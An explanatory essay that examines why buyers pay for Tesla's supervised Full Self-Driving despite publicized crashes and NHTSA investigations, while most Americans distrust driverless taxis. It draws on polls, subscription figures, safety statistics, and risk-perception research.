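# Public acceptance of self-driving systems with known failures, compared with tolerance of errors by other AI systems

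## What it means to accept a machine that is known to fail

Automated driving systems do some or all of the work of driving a car. Some steer, brake and accelerate while a person at the wheel keeps watch, and others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Both kinds are in commercial use in the United States, and Americans respond to them very differently. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is of the first kind, and its crashes have been in the news for years. Even so, three quarters of the cars Tesla delivered in North America in the third quarter of 2026 came with it, at $99 a month, according to Stumpf, in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*. By contrast, 71% of American adults say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported by Bishop (2026) in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*. CoMotion's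 *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* cites a survey in which 42% would still refuse to ride even if assured that the cars were 100% safe.

These figures are compatible because they describe different machines and mostly different people, since Tesla's customers are a small part of the public. A Tesla owner could also pay for FSD every month and be one of the 71% without being inconsistent.

The word "accept" is also imprecise. A known failure is a type of error that the press, a regulator or the maker has publicly reported, so that a user could know of it before choosing the system, though not every user does. Someone who buys a car without having heard of its crashes has accepted the car, but it would be odd to say they have accepted the crashes.

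### Supervised and driverless systems

The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2, or supervised, system. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) explains that a Level 2 system can control both steering and speed but needs continuous human supervision, and that the driver stays legally and morally responsible for what the car does. A Level 3 system drives the car in limited conditions and signals the human to take over when it reaches its limits. A Level 4, or driverless, system has no human responsible for watching it and usually works only within a set area or in certain conditions.

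The levels describe who has to catch the mistakes, not how skilled the system is. Mukherjee and colleagues quote guidance in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, says that an average driver may see no difference between a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system doing the same job.

The same crash reflects different failures in a supervised car and a driverless one. If a car fails to register a stopped lorry and runs into it, the machine has made an error, and in a supervised car the driver has also failed to catch it. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervised system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 999 of every 1,000. The car then crashes once every 10 million miles. To match that crash rate without a driver, the software could make only one dangerous error every 10 million miles, so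 it would have to be a thousand times more reliable.

The crash record of a supervised system is a poor measure of how often the software makes mistakes, because most of the errors that drivers catch never appear in it. Someone who buys FSD is accepting the software together with a human supervisor, usually themselves. Buyers who consider themselves attentive will think this combination is safer than the software alone.

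People also differ in how much choice and control they have over a self-driving car. The owner of a supervised car chose the system and can overrule it. A passenger in a driverless taxi chose the ride but can't take the wheel. A pedestrian crossing in front of either car has neither choice nor control.

Bishop lists driverless cars among the technologies that use AI, and supervised driving systems use it too. Comparing "self-driving cars" with "AI" therefore means comparing one kind of AI with the others, and the phrase "AI errors" is best kept for errors by those other systems, such as a forecasting model that misses, a diagnostic program that misreads a scan, or a chatbot that invents a fact. People who tolerate a chatbot's errors but not a taxi's may be holding cars to a higher standard than other AI, or they may be responding to differences in how the systems are used and what harm their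 errors can do. A chatbot's user can check the answer before acting on it, and a wrong answer often wastes only some time, while a taxi's error can kill someone who never got in. Suppose the same driving software were installed first in a private car with a watchful owner and then in a taxi with an empty front seat. If people tolerated its failures in the private car but not in the taxi, the technology could not explain the difference.

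### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers learn what people accept by asking them or by observing what they do. Economists call the answers stated preferences and the behaviour revealed preferences. Each has two forms that are relevant to driving.

Opinion polls are the simplest way to ask people whether they accept self-driving cars. Unlike sales records, they can cover people who would never buy a Tesla or hail a driverless taxi, including those who will only ever encounter one as pedestrians. Their weakness is that most respondents have to imagine riding in a driverless car, because few have done it. In the Pew survey, only 5% had. Of these riders, 40% described themselves as very or extremely comfortable with the idea of riding, but only 5% of non-riders did. A single survey can't show whether riding reassured people or whether people who were already comfortable were more likely to ride.

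Polls also differ on factual questions, such as how many people have ridden in a driverless car. Pew's 5% comes from February 2026. The TBD National Center, a transport research centre, surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 and found that about 7% had ridden in an automated vehicle. A Gallup poll from October 2025, reported in the Miami Herald, found about 10%. The share who have *ever* taken such a ride should not fall as the services expand, so the differences must come from samples, wording, or what respondents count as a driverless car. If polls can differ by a factor of two on whether people have taken a ride, a difference of a few points in how people feel about driverless cars should not carry much weight.

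A more exacting method is to find a person's safety threshold, the lowest level of safety, relative to human drivers, at which they say they would accept a machine driver. Engineers and regulators can compare this threshold with a crash rate, but people are bad at the kind of judgement it requires. *Risk within reason*, an essay on risk policy, observes that individuals have great difficulty telling a risk of one in 10 million from a risk of one in 100,000, though the second is a hundred times the first. Respondents also may not believe the safety level stated in the question. The 42% who would refuse a perfectly safe taxi either doubted that it was perfectly safe or objected for a reason unrelated to safety, and we can't tell which from their answer.

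Purchases don't show what buyers think of the risk, although they seem like stronger evidence because they cost money. Economists use them to estimate willingness to pay, the most that a person would give for a feature. But a sale shows only that the buyer thought the whole package was worth its price, and the same $99 also pays for a more restful commute and perhaps for the hope that the software will improve. Buyers are also self-selected. Auto Service World's *Consumers cool on autonomous vehicles* describes a public that is deeply sceptical of both Tesla's self-driving technology and driverless cars, so the people who pay for FSD are a poor guide to those who don't.

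Subscriber counts need careful interpretation. Stumpf gives 1.74 million FSD subscribers worldwide, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, points out that the total includes people who bought the software outright, under a definition taken from the chief executive's pay deal. Monthly subscribers decide each month whether to keep paying, while outright buyers decided only once and may have become less keen on the product since.

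Observed use, the fourth kind, covers how often drivers switch a system on, where they look, and how quickly they take over. It comes closest to showing what people rely on, and it can reveal behavior they would not admit to in a survey. But using a system does not necessarily mean endorsing it. Mukherjee and colleagues note that drivers had covered more than a billion miles with FSD by about 2023 or 2024, but that total does not show for how many of those miles somebody was properly watching. A driver whose attention has drifted after months without trouble (researchers call this complacency) is taking a larger risk than before, probably without having decided to.

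### The human baseline

Setting a safety threshold relative to human drivers requires a measure of how safe human drivers are. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives an estimated 36,640 road deaths for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles travelled, the second-lowest rate on record. That is one death in about 91 million miles, so a ten-mile trip carries roughly a one in nine million chance that somebody dies. This is close to the smaller of the two risks that people struggle to tell apart, which suggests that few respondents have an intuitive sense of what "twice as safe as a human" means.

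NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* puts deaths in the first quarter of 2026 at 7,770, down 4.3% from a year earlier. A first quarter makes a poor baseline because the fatality rate tends to rise later in the year. In 2014, for example, it rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for January to June 2026. The council, a non-profit, counts some deaths that NHTSA leaves out, such as those on private property, so its rates aren't directly comparable with NHTSA's.

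The annual figure of 1.10 is the best single number, but it averages over very different drivers, vehicles and conditions, including drunk and sober drivers, motorcycles, old cars without modern brakes, and rural highways at night. A taxi fleet that keeps to city streets at moderate speeds should have a lower rate even with ordinary human drivers. The figure also counts only deaths, which are so rare per mile that a small fleet could run for years without one and its record would still prove very little.

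### Chosen risks and dreaded risks

The idea that people judge a risk by more than its size predates these machines. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used historical accident statistics to estimate how much danger the American public would accept, assuming that they reflected trade-offs society had already made. For each activity, Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and compared them with the benefit in dollars, which for a chosen activity such as skiing was roughly what people spent on it. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, people accepted risks about 1,000 times greater when they had chosen them than when someone else had imposed them.

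By that factor, a public that tolerates 36,640 road deaths a year as a chosen risk would tolerate about 37 if the risk were imposed.

It would be rash to use the number that way, because accident statistics only show what risks people lived with. Reading them as a measure of what people found acceptable assumes that they knew the risks and had real alternatives, and a commuter in a suburb without buses may have had neither. In a 1980 study summarised in the blog post *Facts and Fears* (2009), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein raised a different doubt, that the accepted view of involuntary risk might need revising. Imposed risks tend to be bad in other ways too. A nuclear plant is involuntary for its neighbours, but it is also new to them, beyond their control and capable of killing many people at once. Any of these could explain what Starr attributed to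 choice.

Passengers choose to ride in driverless taxis, so on Starr's account they should tolerate the risk. If most people balk anyway, choice can't fully explain their attitude, and control is an obvious candidate for the rest of the explanation.

In a series of studies from the late 1970s on, Slovic and colleagues asked volunteers to rate dozens of hazards on many scales, such as how well science understood the hazard and how far a person could control it, then looked for scales that correlated. Two dimensions explained most of the pattern. One was dread, which combined a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, and a sense that the risk fell unfairly. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, or slow to show their effects. Lay people's sense of risk followed dread especially closely and could differ greatly from the death toll. In one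 comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth and motor vehicles first.

Slovic saw more than ignorance in this, because an accident in an unfamiliar system may be the first sign of a fault that will recur. That is a reasonable way to think about a driverless crash, since every car that runs the same software may have the same fault. When a human driver runs a red light, other drivers don't become more likely to do so.

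The main objection to Slovic's results is that they rely on averages. The two dimensions fit well when researchers average the ratings over a group and compare hazards, but, as the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued at length, they are much worse at explaining why one person fears a given hazard and another doesn't. The ratings also come from questionnaires, so they have all the limits of stated preferences. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, thought that researchers could adapt such methods to measure perceived benefits as well, but doubted that they could identify a socially acceptable level of risk.

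### Judging oneself and judging a machine

The better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average, comes up constantly in arguments about self-driving cars. Driving is the textbook case. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 88% of a group of American students placed themselves in the safer half of the drivers in the room. Some of them must have been wrong, since only half the group could be in the safer half. Most drivers can, however, be safer than the mean if a reckless few cause a large share of the crashes.

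Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, explains public resistance mainly by this effect, arguing that people compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves, so a machine that beats the real average driver still seems to fall short. This is plausible, but it may not explain very much. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), 72% of respondents said that a car they drove themselves was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 65% said the same of a car driven by an average person. Self-flattery could account for the seven-point difference, but it can't easily account for the 65% who ranked an average driver above the machine.

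Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm that performs as well as a human or better, often after seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists coined the term in 2015 for experiments in which people lost confidence in a computer forecaster faster than in a human one after watching both err. The condition about performance is essential because it is sensible to reject a machine that performs worse. People who wrongly believe a machine performs worse are making a factual mistake, which better information might correct, and many of YouGov's 65% could be among them. To distinguish aversion from this mistake, a researcher has to show people how well the machine performs and see whether they still prefer the human.

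## Tesla's paid upgrade: what buyers spent and what they could know

Tesla began selling Full Self-Driving in October 2016, years before the software could do anything for buyers. The option cost $3,000 on top of a $5,000 package called Enhanced Autopilot, and Tesla promised to send the software to the car once it was ready. A small group of testers got a version that could drive on city streets in October 2020, and every North American buyer could have it by late 2022. For the first six years, most of the money was paid in the hope that Tesla would deliver the software, so it is little evidence of whether anyone accepted the failures of a working product.

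Tesla raised the price of Full Self-Driving from $5,000 in April 2019 to $6,000 in May, $7,000 in August, $8,000 by July 2020 and $15,000 by September 2022, according to *Tesla's $15K Full Self-Driving Option* (Stumpf, 2023). From July 2021 owners could also subscribe for about $200 a month. Tesla cut the one-off price to $12,000 in September 2023 and to $8,000 in April 2024, when it also halved the subscription to $99. Lambert reports that the one-off sale ended on 14 February 2026, and new customers in the United States can now only subscribe.

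A subscriber paying $99 a month would take more than twelve years to spend $15,000. Subscribers also risked less because they could stop paying if they disliked the software, whereas people who bought it in 2022 could not get their money back or move the software to another car without paying again.

### How many people pay

The discussion centers on two figures from Tesla's third quarter of 2026, the 75% take-up rate on new North American cars and the 1.74 million active subscriptions worldwide. They should be considered separately because Tesla has defined only one of them.

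A footnote to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that the total number of "subscribers" includes outright buyers but not free trials. Lambert points out that outright buyers stay in the total for as long as the car is active, and that hundreds of thousands of them paid for unsupervised driving that Tesla has yet to deliver. According to Stumpf, Tesla also disclosed that monthly payers now make up more than half of the total. That means 870,000 or more pay monthly, and up to 870,000 bought the software outright.

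The 75% is harder to interpret because Tesla has not said what counts as signing up. Every new Tesla comes with a free month of FSD, and Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's AI software, said that people were signing up despite the free month. Tesla excludes free trials from the 1.74 million, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it also excludes them from the 75%. A buyer who subscribes at delivery and cancels three weeks later may well be in the 75%, and Tesla has not yet published how long subscribers stay.

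The paying share is much smaller among all Teslas ever delivered. Tesla's finance chief put it at roughly 12% in October 2025, according to 42HOW's *Tesla's AI Advancements* (2025). That matches the 1.04 million subscriptions and 8.5 million cars Tesla reported for that quarter. A year later, the figures were 1.74 million subscriptions and 10.2 million cars, or 17%. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had earlier disputed press reports of 2%, which came from a narrower estimate of how many owners paid after a free trial in 2024. The 17% share of the fleet is compatible with the 75% share of new buyers because the fleet includes cars in countries where Tesla doesn't sell FSD and cars whose owners turned it down at $15,000.

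In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer, the lane-keeping half of basic Autopilot, on new cars in the United States and Canada, leaving only cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Anyone who wanted a new Tesla to steer itself along a highway now had to pay for FSD. Part of the $99 therefore pays for a feature that used to be included at no extra charge, and some subscribers may want only that feature.

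The timing partly fits the idea that withdrawing basic Autopilot pushed buyers towards the paid upgrade. Tesla added about 60,000 subscriptions in the last quarter of 2025 and 180,000 in the first quarter of 2026, although it delivered fewer cars. But Tesla also ended the one-off sale that quarter, and a last rush of outright buyers would also have raised the count. The withdrawal does not easily explain why take-up jumped from 55% in the second quarter to 75% in the third, because new cars lacked basic Autopilot in both. Something else must have changed, whether in the software, the sales pitch or the way Tesla counts.

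### What was public, and when

Anyone who bought FSD on its first day could have known about a fatal crash five months earlier, in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway. Two more deaths on Autopilot made national news, one in California in 2018 and another in Florida in 2019, when a Tesla again drove under a crossing lorry. These were failures of the older system, and FSD itself had no record yet.

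Federal recalls came later. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD because the software could roll through stop signs and cross intersections illegally. In December 2023, it recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers from misusing it. Tesla sent new software over the air in both cases, so owners didn't have to take their cars to a garage.

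The investigations of FSD have been more specific. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened one covering 2.41 million cars, which it described in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, and FSD relies on cameras alone, which work poorly in glare, fog and dust. To address this, Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras have lost their view and warn the driver in time.

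By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the warning software did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had developed an update that, by its own analysis, might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA widened the case to 3.2 million cars and raised it to an engineering analysis, which usually comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The case was still open in July 2026.

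In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations, covering 2.88 million cars and citing 58 incidents, 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Most of the reports in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) involve cars that drove through red lights or moved into an opposing lane. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, as one would expect from a software fault, which could affect any car using FSD there rather than just one bad driver's. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at that intersection.

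Some cars in these reports entered the opposing lane with little notice to the driver. Anyone who bought FSD expecting to catch its mistakes by watching carefully can do so only when there is enough time to react, and NHTSA is asking whether drivers had enough time in these cases.

Dividing 58 incidents by the billions of miles that customers have driven with FSD would not show how dangerous it is, because nobody knows what share of incidents reached NHTSA. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its own data and labelling kept it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla's review of its records is also slow. In January 2026, when NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 February to answer some of its questions about traffic violations, Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand.

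The public can wait months for a fatal crash to appear in federal reports. Tesla reported the one in the low-visibility case on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened on 28 November 2023. In between, Tesla gave American owners a free month of FSD and cut the price of the subscription and the purchase. Nobody who tried or bought the software that spring could have learned of this death from the federal crash reports, and by the definition used here it was not yet a known failure. Tesla began work on a better warning system the day after it filed the report. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit into why Tesla's crash reports were arriving late.

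Someone deciding whether to pay $99 for FSD would most want to know which crashes involved it, and which version, but even a prompt report can leave this out. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey that killed an 82-year-old. A month later, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covered another death in the same state. In both cases Tesla's data confirmed that a driver-assistance system was on, but the system is identified only as "Autopilot or FSD." In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* and blamed redactions in the federal records for how little the public can learn from them.

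A report that Autopilot was on during a crash doesn't prove that it failed. In one fatal crash, a Tesla hit a family's house in Texas. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A buyer who relied on a count of crash headlines would blame the software for that death.

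A reasonably curious buyer in late 2026 could know that FSD sometimes runs red lights, that glare and fog can blind it without warning, and that people have died in, or been killed by, Teslas that were driving themselves. How often any of this happens per mile was not public. Even NHTSA, the regulator, lacked the figures, and in July it was still asking Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

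### Did the bad news hurt sales?

Tesla's quarterly subscription counts allow a rough test. Tesla (2026) gives 0.85 million subscriptions for the first quarter of 2025, and later reports give the counts for subsequent quarters. The last delivery figure in the table comes from a Tesla press release (2026).

| Quarter | Active subscriptions (millions) | Change | Cars delivered worldwide | What became public or changed |
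| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 0.85 | | 336,681 | |
| Q2 2025 | 0.95 | +0.10 | 384,122 | |
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 | +0.09 | 497,099 | Audit of late crash reports |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 | +0.06 | 418,227 | Traffic-violation investigation opens |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 | +0.18 | 358,023 | Basic Autopilot withdrawn; one-off sale ends; low-visibility case upgraded |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 | +0.20 | 480,126 | |
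| Q3 2026 | 1.74 | +0.26 | 486,532 | New Jersey stop-sign death reported |

Subscriptions grew most slowly in the fourth quarter of 2025, when NHTSA opened the traffic-violation case. Deliveries also fell that quarter, after a federal tax credit for electric cars expired at the end of September, so new subscriptions per 100 cars delivered are a fairer measure. That rate dropped from about 18 in the third quarter to about 14 in the fourth. However, Tesla rounds its subscription totals to the nearest 10,000, so each quarterly change could be off by as much as 10,000 either way. The true rate could be anywhere from 16 to 20 in the third quarter and from 12 to 17 in the fourth. Because these ranges overlap, the rate may have dipped slightly or not at all.

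The escalation of the low-visibility case on 18 March 2026 is a better test because it involved a death, a finding that warnings had failed and talk of a recall. In the next two quarters, Tesla added subscriptions faster than in any other quarter in the series.

That makes a collapse in demand very unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate effect, because other changes were pushing subscriptions up. Tesla had removed the free alternative, had begun sending a version of its newer software to cars with older computers, and was opening new markets in Europe (where it has since dropped the name Full Self-Driving after German objections; Lambert (2026), *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The 260,000 subscriptions of the third quarter equal more than half of the cars it delivered worldwide, so owners of older cars were probably subscribing too. If Tesla lost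 20,000 subscribers that quarter because of the news from NHTSA, these totals wouldn't show it. Weekly cancellations around each announcement would be much better evidence.

The series starts too late to show whether the December 2023 recall affected demand. Tesla cut the upgrade's prices four months after the recall, which could be a sign of weak demand, but its car sales were falling at the time and it had already cut the upgrade's price once before the recall.

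Even if demand didn't change, sales figures can't show whether buyers accepted a known failure. Some buyers may never have heard about the investigations. Others may have always assumed that cars using the software would sometimes crash, so they learned nothing new from the nine crashes in glare and fog, and only this second group accepted a known failure.

### Tesla's own safety figures

Buyers who looked for a crash rate would probably have found one published by Tesla, which has released safety reports since 2018. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot on, one for every 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it, and one for about every 670,000 miles for the average American driver. Someone who took these numbers at face value would conclude that Autopilot made driving more than ten times safer.

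By Tesla's own figures, its cars went almost twice as far between crashes as the average car even when Autopilot was off, so Autopilot can't be responsible for that part of the advantage. The average car in America is more than twelve years old, and many cars lack automatic emergency braking, whereas most Teslas are recent and all come with it. People who can afford a new Tesla also differ from the average driver in age and where they live.

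This leaves a gap of about five and a half times between Teslas with Autopilot on and Teslas with it off, but the two groups drive on different types of road. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes per mile are much rarer than in town. Suppose human drivers crash once every 2 million miles on highways and once every 500,000 miles on city streets, and a machine is exactly as safe as they are on each. If 90% of the machine's miles are on highways, it will average about 1.5 million miles between crashes, while human drivers who do 30% of their miles on highways will average about 650,000. The machine will look more than twice as safe even though it is no safer on either type of road. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall reanalysed some of Tesla's earlier figures, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over other Teslas disappeared once he accounted for road type.

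Differing definitions also make the crash figures hard to compare. Tesla counted a crash when an airbag or similar restraint went off, while the national figure drew on police-reported crashes, many of which are too mild to trigger one. Tesla attributed a crash to the system only if the system had been on within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA's July 2026 letter asked about crashes in which FSD had been on at any time in the last 15 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel eight seconds before a collision, because the car has driven into a dangerous position, counts as a manual driver under Tesla's definition and as an FSD user under NHTSA's.

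In November 2025 Tesla published separate figures for FSD, reporting roughly 5 million miles between major collisions, against 700,000 for the average driver. It now distinguished major from minor collisions, which partly answers the complaint about definitions. The comparison still favours Tesla because its cars are newer than average and because drivers can switch FSD off where they don't trust it, so the hardest miles are counted as manual driving. As with any supervised system, the FSD figure also reflects the software and its driver together.

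None of this shows that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving, and it may be safer. A fair comparison would need crash counts and mileage for the same cars on the same kinds of road, with FSD on and off, and only Tesla has all of that data.

### What the convenience is worth

Even if buyers can't measure the risk, the amount they would pay may show how much they want the product. Before FSD worked, Daziano, Sarrias and Leard gave 1,260 people a series of hypothetical car purchases in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay to Let Cars Drive for Them?* (2017). They estimated that the average household would pay about $3,500 for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation.

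The method estimates a price from people's choices, so they don't have to name one. Leard described the method in a later talk with the same title. Each person chose between cars eight times, with prices set around what they expected to spend on their next car. Someone who turns down an automated car at $26,000 when the ordinary one costs $20,000, but takes it at $23,000, must value the automation at between $3,000 and $6,000. Combining many such choices from many people gives an estimate for the whole sample.

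Readers who have FSD in mind can easily misread the $3,500. The survey dates from September 2014, and its designers, after testing the wording on a focus group, defined "some automation" as automatic crash avoidance, a safety feature that steps in when the driver errs. FSD instead relies on the driver to correct its mistakes. "Full automation" meant the Google car, a driverless system. The experiment therefore did not offer a supervised system, and we can't assume that people would value one at a price between the two.

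The spread around the average is more useful. Demand fell into roughly equal groups with high, modest and no interest. A significant share of the sample would have paid more than $10,000 for full automation, while many would have paid nothing. A company can therefore charge $15,000 and still find customers, even though the average person would never pay it. The spread is also a reason not to treat Tesla's early buyers as typical. The survey is limited because its choices were hypothetical and nobody had to pay.

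Resale values involve real money but are weaker evidence than they seem. Stumpf's report of a $3,900 trade-in value for a $15,000 option became well-known evidence that FSD was nearly worthless, but it rests on one quote from Tesla to the owner of a 2020 Model Y. FSD cost between $5,000 and $8,000 when that owner bought it, not $15,000, so it had kept between 49% and 78% of its price after about three years. The whole car, quoted at $37,700, had kept a little over half, so by this measure the software held its value about as well as the car.

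Other dealers offered less, and owners on Reddit reported that the used-car chain CarMax offered nothing extra for FSD. These low offers don't measure how much people feared a crash, because they could have other causes. A dealer's offer depends on what the next customer will pay, and in 2023 that customer could rent the same software for $200 a month. A dealer's pricing screen could also lack a box for FSD, as one owner was told.

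### Convenience against risk: an illustration

The fee can be set against the risk with some simple arithmetic. The figures that follow are an illustration and not an estimate of what FSD does. Suppose that it raises the risk of a fatal crash by 10%, for someone who drives 1,000 miles a month at the 2025 American average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The Department of Transportation values a life saved at about $13.7 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of a safety rule. The added risk then costs

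(1.10 ÷ 100,000,000) × 1,000 × 10% × $13.7 million ≈ $15 a month.

The $15 is less than a sixth of the $99 fee. FSD would have to raise the risk of death by about two thirds for the dollar value of the added risk to equal the fee. Injuries account for more of the total harm from crashes than deaths do, so including them might raise the $15 to around $50, still well below the fee. But the average also counts deaths of pedestrians and people in other cars, so a buyer who considered only the people inside the Tesla would arrive at a lower figure.

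A sensible buyer weighs the convenience against the fee and the risk combined. Someone who values relief from the daily commute at $150 a month would still subscribe if the fee were $99 and they valued avoiding the risk at $15. The risk would deter only people who value the convenience at between $99 and $114, and there may not be many of them. So even if every customer had known of a 10% rise in fatal risk and weighed it correctly, sales might hardly have fallen. The lack of a dip in Tesla's sales therefore doesn't show whether buyers took the risk into account.

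No driver could discover such a difference from experience. At 1,000 miles a month and average risk, a person would have to drive for about 7,600 years to expect one fatal crash. With 10% more risk, it would take about 6,900 years. Customers had driven 6 billion miles with FSD by October 2025, according to 42HOW. At the average rate, that distance would result in about 66 deaths, and chance alone would often move the number up or down by eight. A 10% rise in risk would add fewer than seven deaths. Even with a fair comparison, it would take roughly 36 billion miles for a rise of that size to show clearly.

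Drivers see smaller errors, such as a late brake or a missed turn, and may judge the software by those. Small errors are probably a poor guide to fatal ones. In the low-visibility crashes, the car gave its driver no sign of trouble until the last moment.

### What a purchase leaves open

Many buyers, unlike the one in the illustration, probably think that FSD reduces risk. Between 2016 and 2018 a market-research firm, MaritzCX, asked 527,357 people who had just bought a new car about self-driving vehicles, and Leard found a strong link between expecting such vehicles to reduce accidents and wanting to buy one. The question was about self-driving cars in general, and people may also exaggerate the safety of something they already want. Still, people who pay for FSD are probably at least as convinced of its safety as everyone else, especially after reading Tesla's figures.

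Someone with that belief counts the change in risk as a benefit. A buyer who expects FSD to cut the risk of death by 10% gets $15 worth of safety a month on top of the convenience, and would sooner describe the $99 as spending on safety than as payment for something tolerably dangerous. Such a buyer could know about every crash in NHTSA's files and reason that human drivers do worse. Whether they have "accepted" FSD's failures depends on whether people can be said to accept a risk they think they are reducing.

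Some buyers may also have misunderstood their role. NHTSA wrote to Tesla in July 2026 that the circumstances of the nine low-visibility crashes suggest the drivers may not have known that FSD had stopped seeing properly, or that they needed to step in. If so, they had paid for a supervised system but were treating it as a driverless one, at least for those few seconds.

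## How drivers use supervised systems they know can fail

Regular users of a supervised system have usually seen it make mistakes, but a new buyer may not know of any. Regular users' habits are therefore better evidence of how people live with a machine's failures than sales figures are.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed 604 regular users of three supervised systems, all of which require the driver to watch the road: General Motors' Super Cruise (200 people), Nissan's ProPILOT Assist (202) and Tesla's Autopilot (202). According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

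Many of these people had had to take over suddenly because the car did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. Around 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had once switched off and would not restart, which is how both systems respond to a driver who keeps ignoring warnings. The true share is lower, since some had mistaken an ordinary pause for this lockout. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), the journal version of the survey, adds that many Super Cruise and Autopilot users thought they could do other things better, and more often, with the system on.

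Tesla's choice of name does not easily explain the 42%, since Super Cruise has a less suggestive name and a higher figure. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long stretches, which may matter more. The owners also differed in age, with most Super Cruise owners over 50 and a quarter of the Autopilot owners under 35. Each group had about 200 people, so the two larger percentages could each be off by seven points, and only the gap between them and ProPILOT's figure is reliable. The percentages also don't show whether users are comfortable treating the car as self-driving everywhere or only in some conditions, such as on an empty highway.

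### What users gain and what they put up with

Two sets of interviews help explain why people keep using these systems. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022, for an average of 78 minutes each. Most had both Autopilot and FSD Beta, the test version of FSD that Tesla was then giving to selected owners. By far the most common benefit was relief, with 73 drivers saying that Autopilot made driving less work and 33 saying that it made driving less stressful. Another 15 said they drove less aggressively because they no longer cared much about passing the car in front. Forty-four described long road trips that they took because of Autopilot or found easier with it.

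Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024. One had driven "maybe a mile" of a 600-mile trip by hand. Several said the software had detected hazards, such as a cyclist or a pedestrian, before they did, and one believed it had saved them by swerving away from a car that ran a red light.

These users also described potentially dangerous failures. One took the wheel because they estimated that the car was less than a foot from a slowing truck. Another had to steer out of a merge because FSD had failed to detect the oncoming cars. A third had watched FSD handle an intersection the same way 98 times out of 100, then do something different for no reason the driver could see.

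Fifteen of the 17 nonetheless reported their use of FSD as 90% or more. Some managed the failures by choosing when and where to use it. One user turned it on only in traffic and on road trips, and another only on a stretch of road where it had done well. Others learned how it behaved and stepped in when needed, for instance by pressing the accelerator when it hesitated at a stop sign. They had little formal help, and most learned from YouTube, other owners, or trial and error.

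Neither group is typical of drivers, or even of Tesla drivers. The Delft sample was 91% male and 30% engineers, and came largely from online Tesla forums. Mukherjee and colleagues accepted only people who had been using FSD for at least six months. This excluded anyone who tried it, had a fright and cancelled, so we can learn from the interviews why people keep using FSD, but not how many quit.

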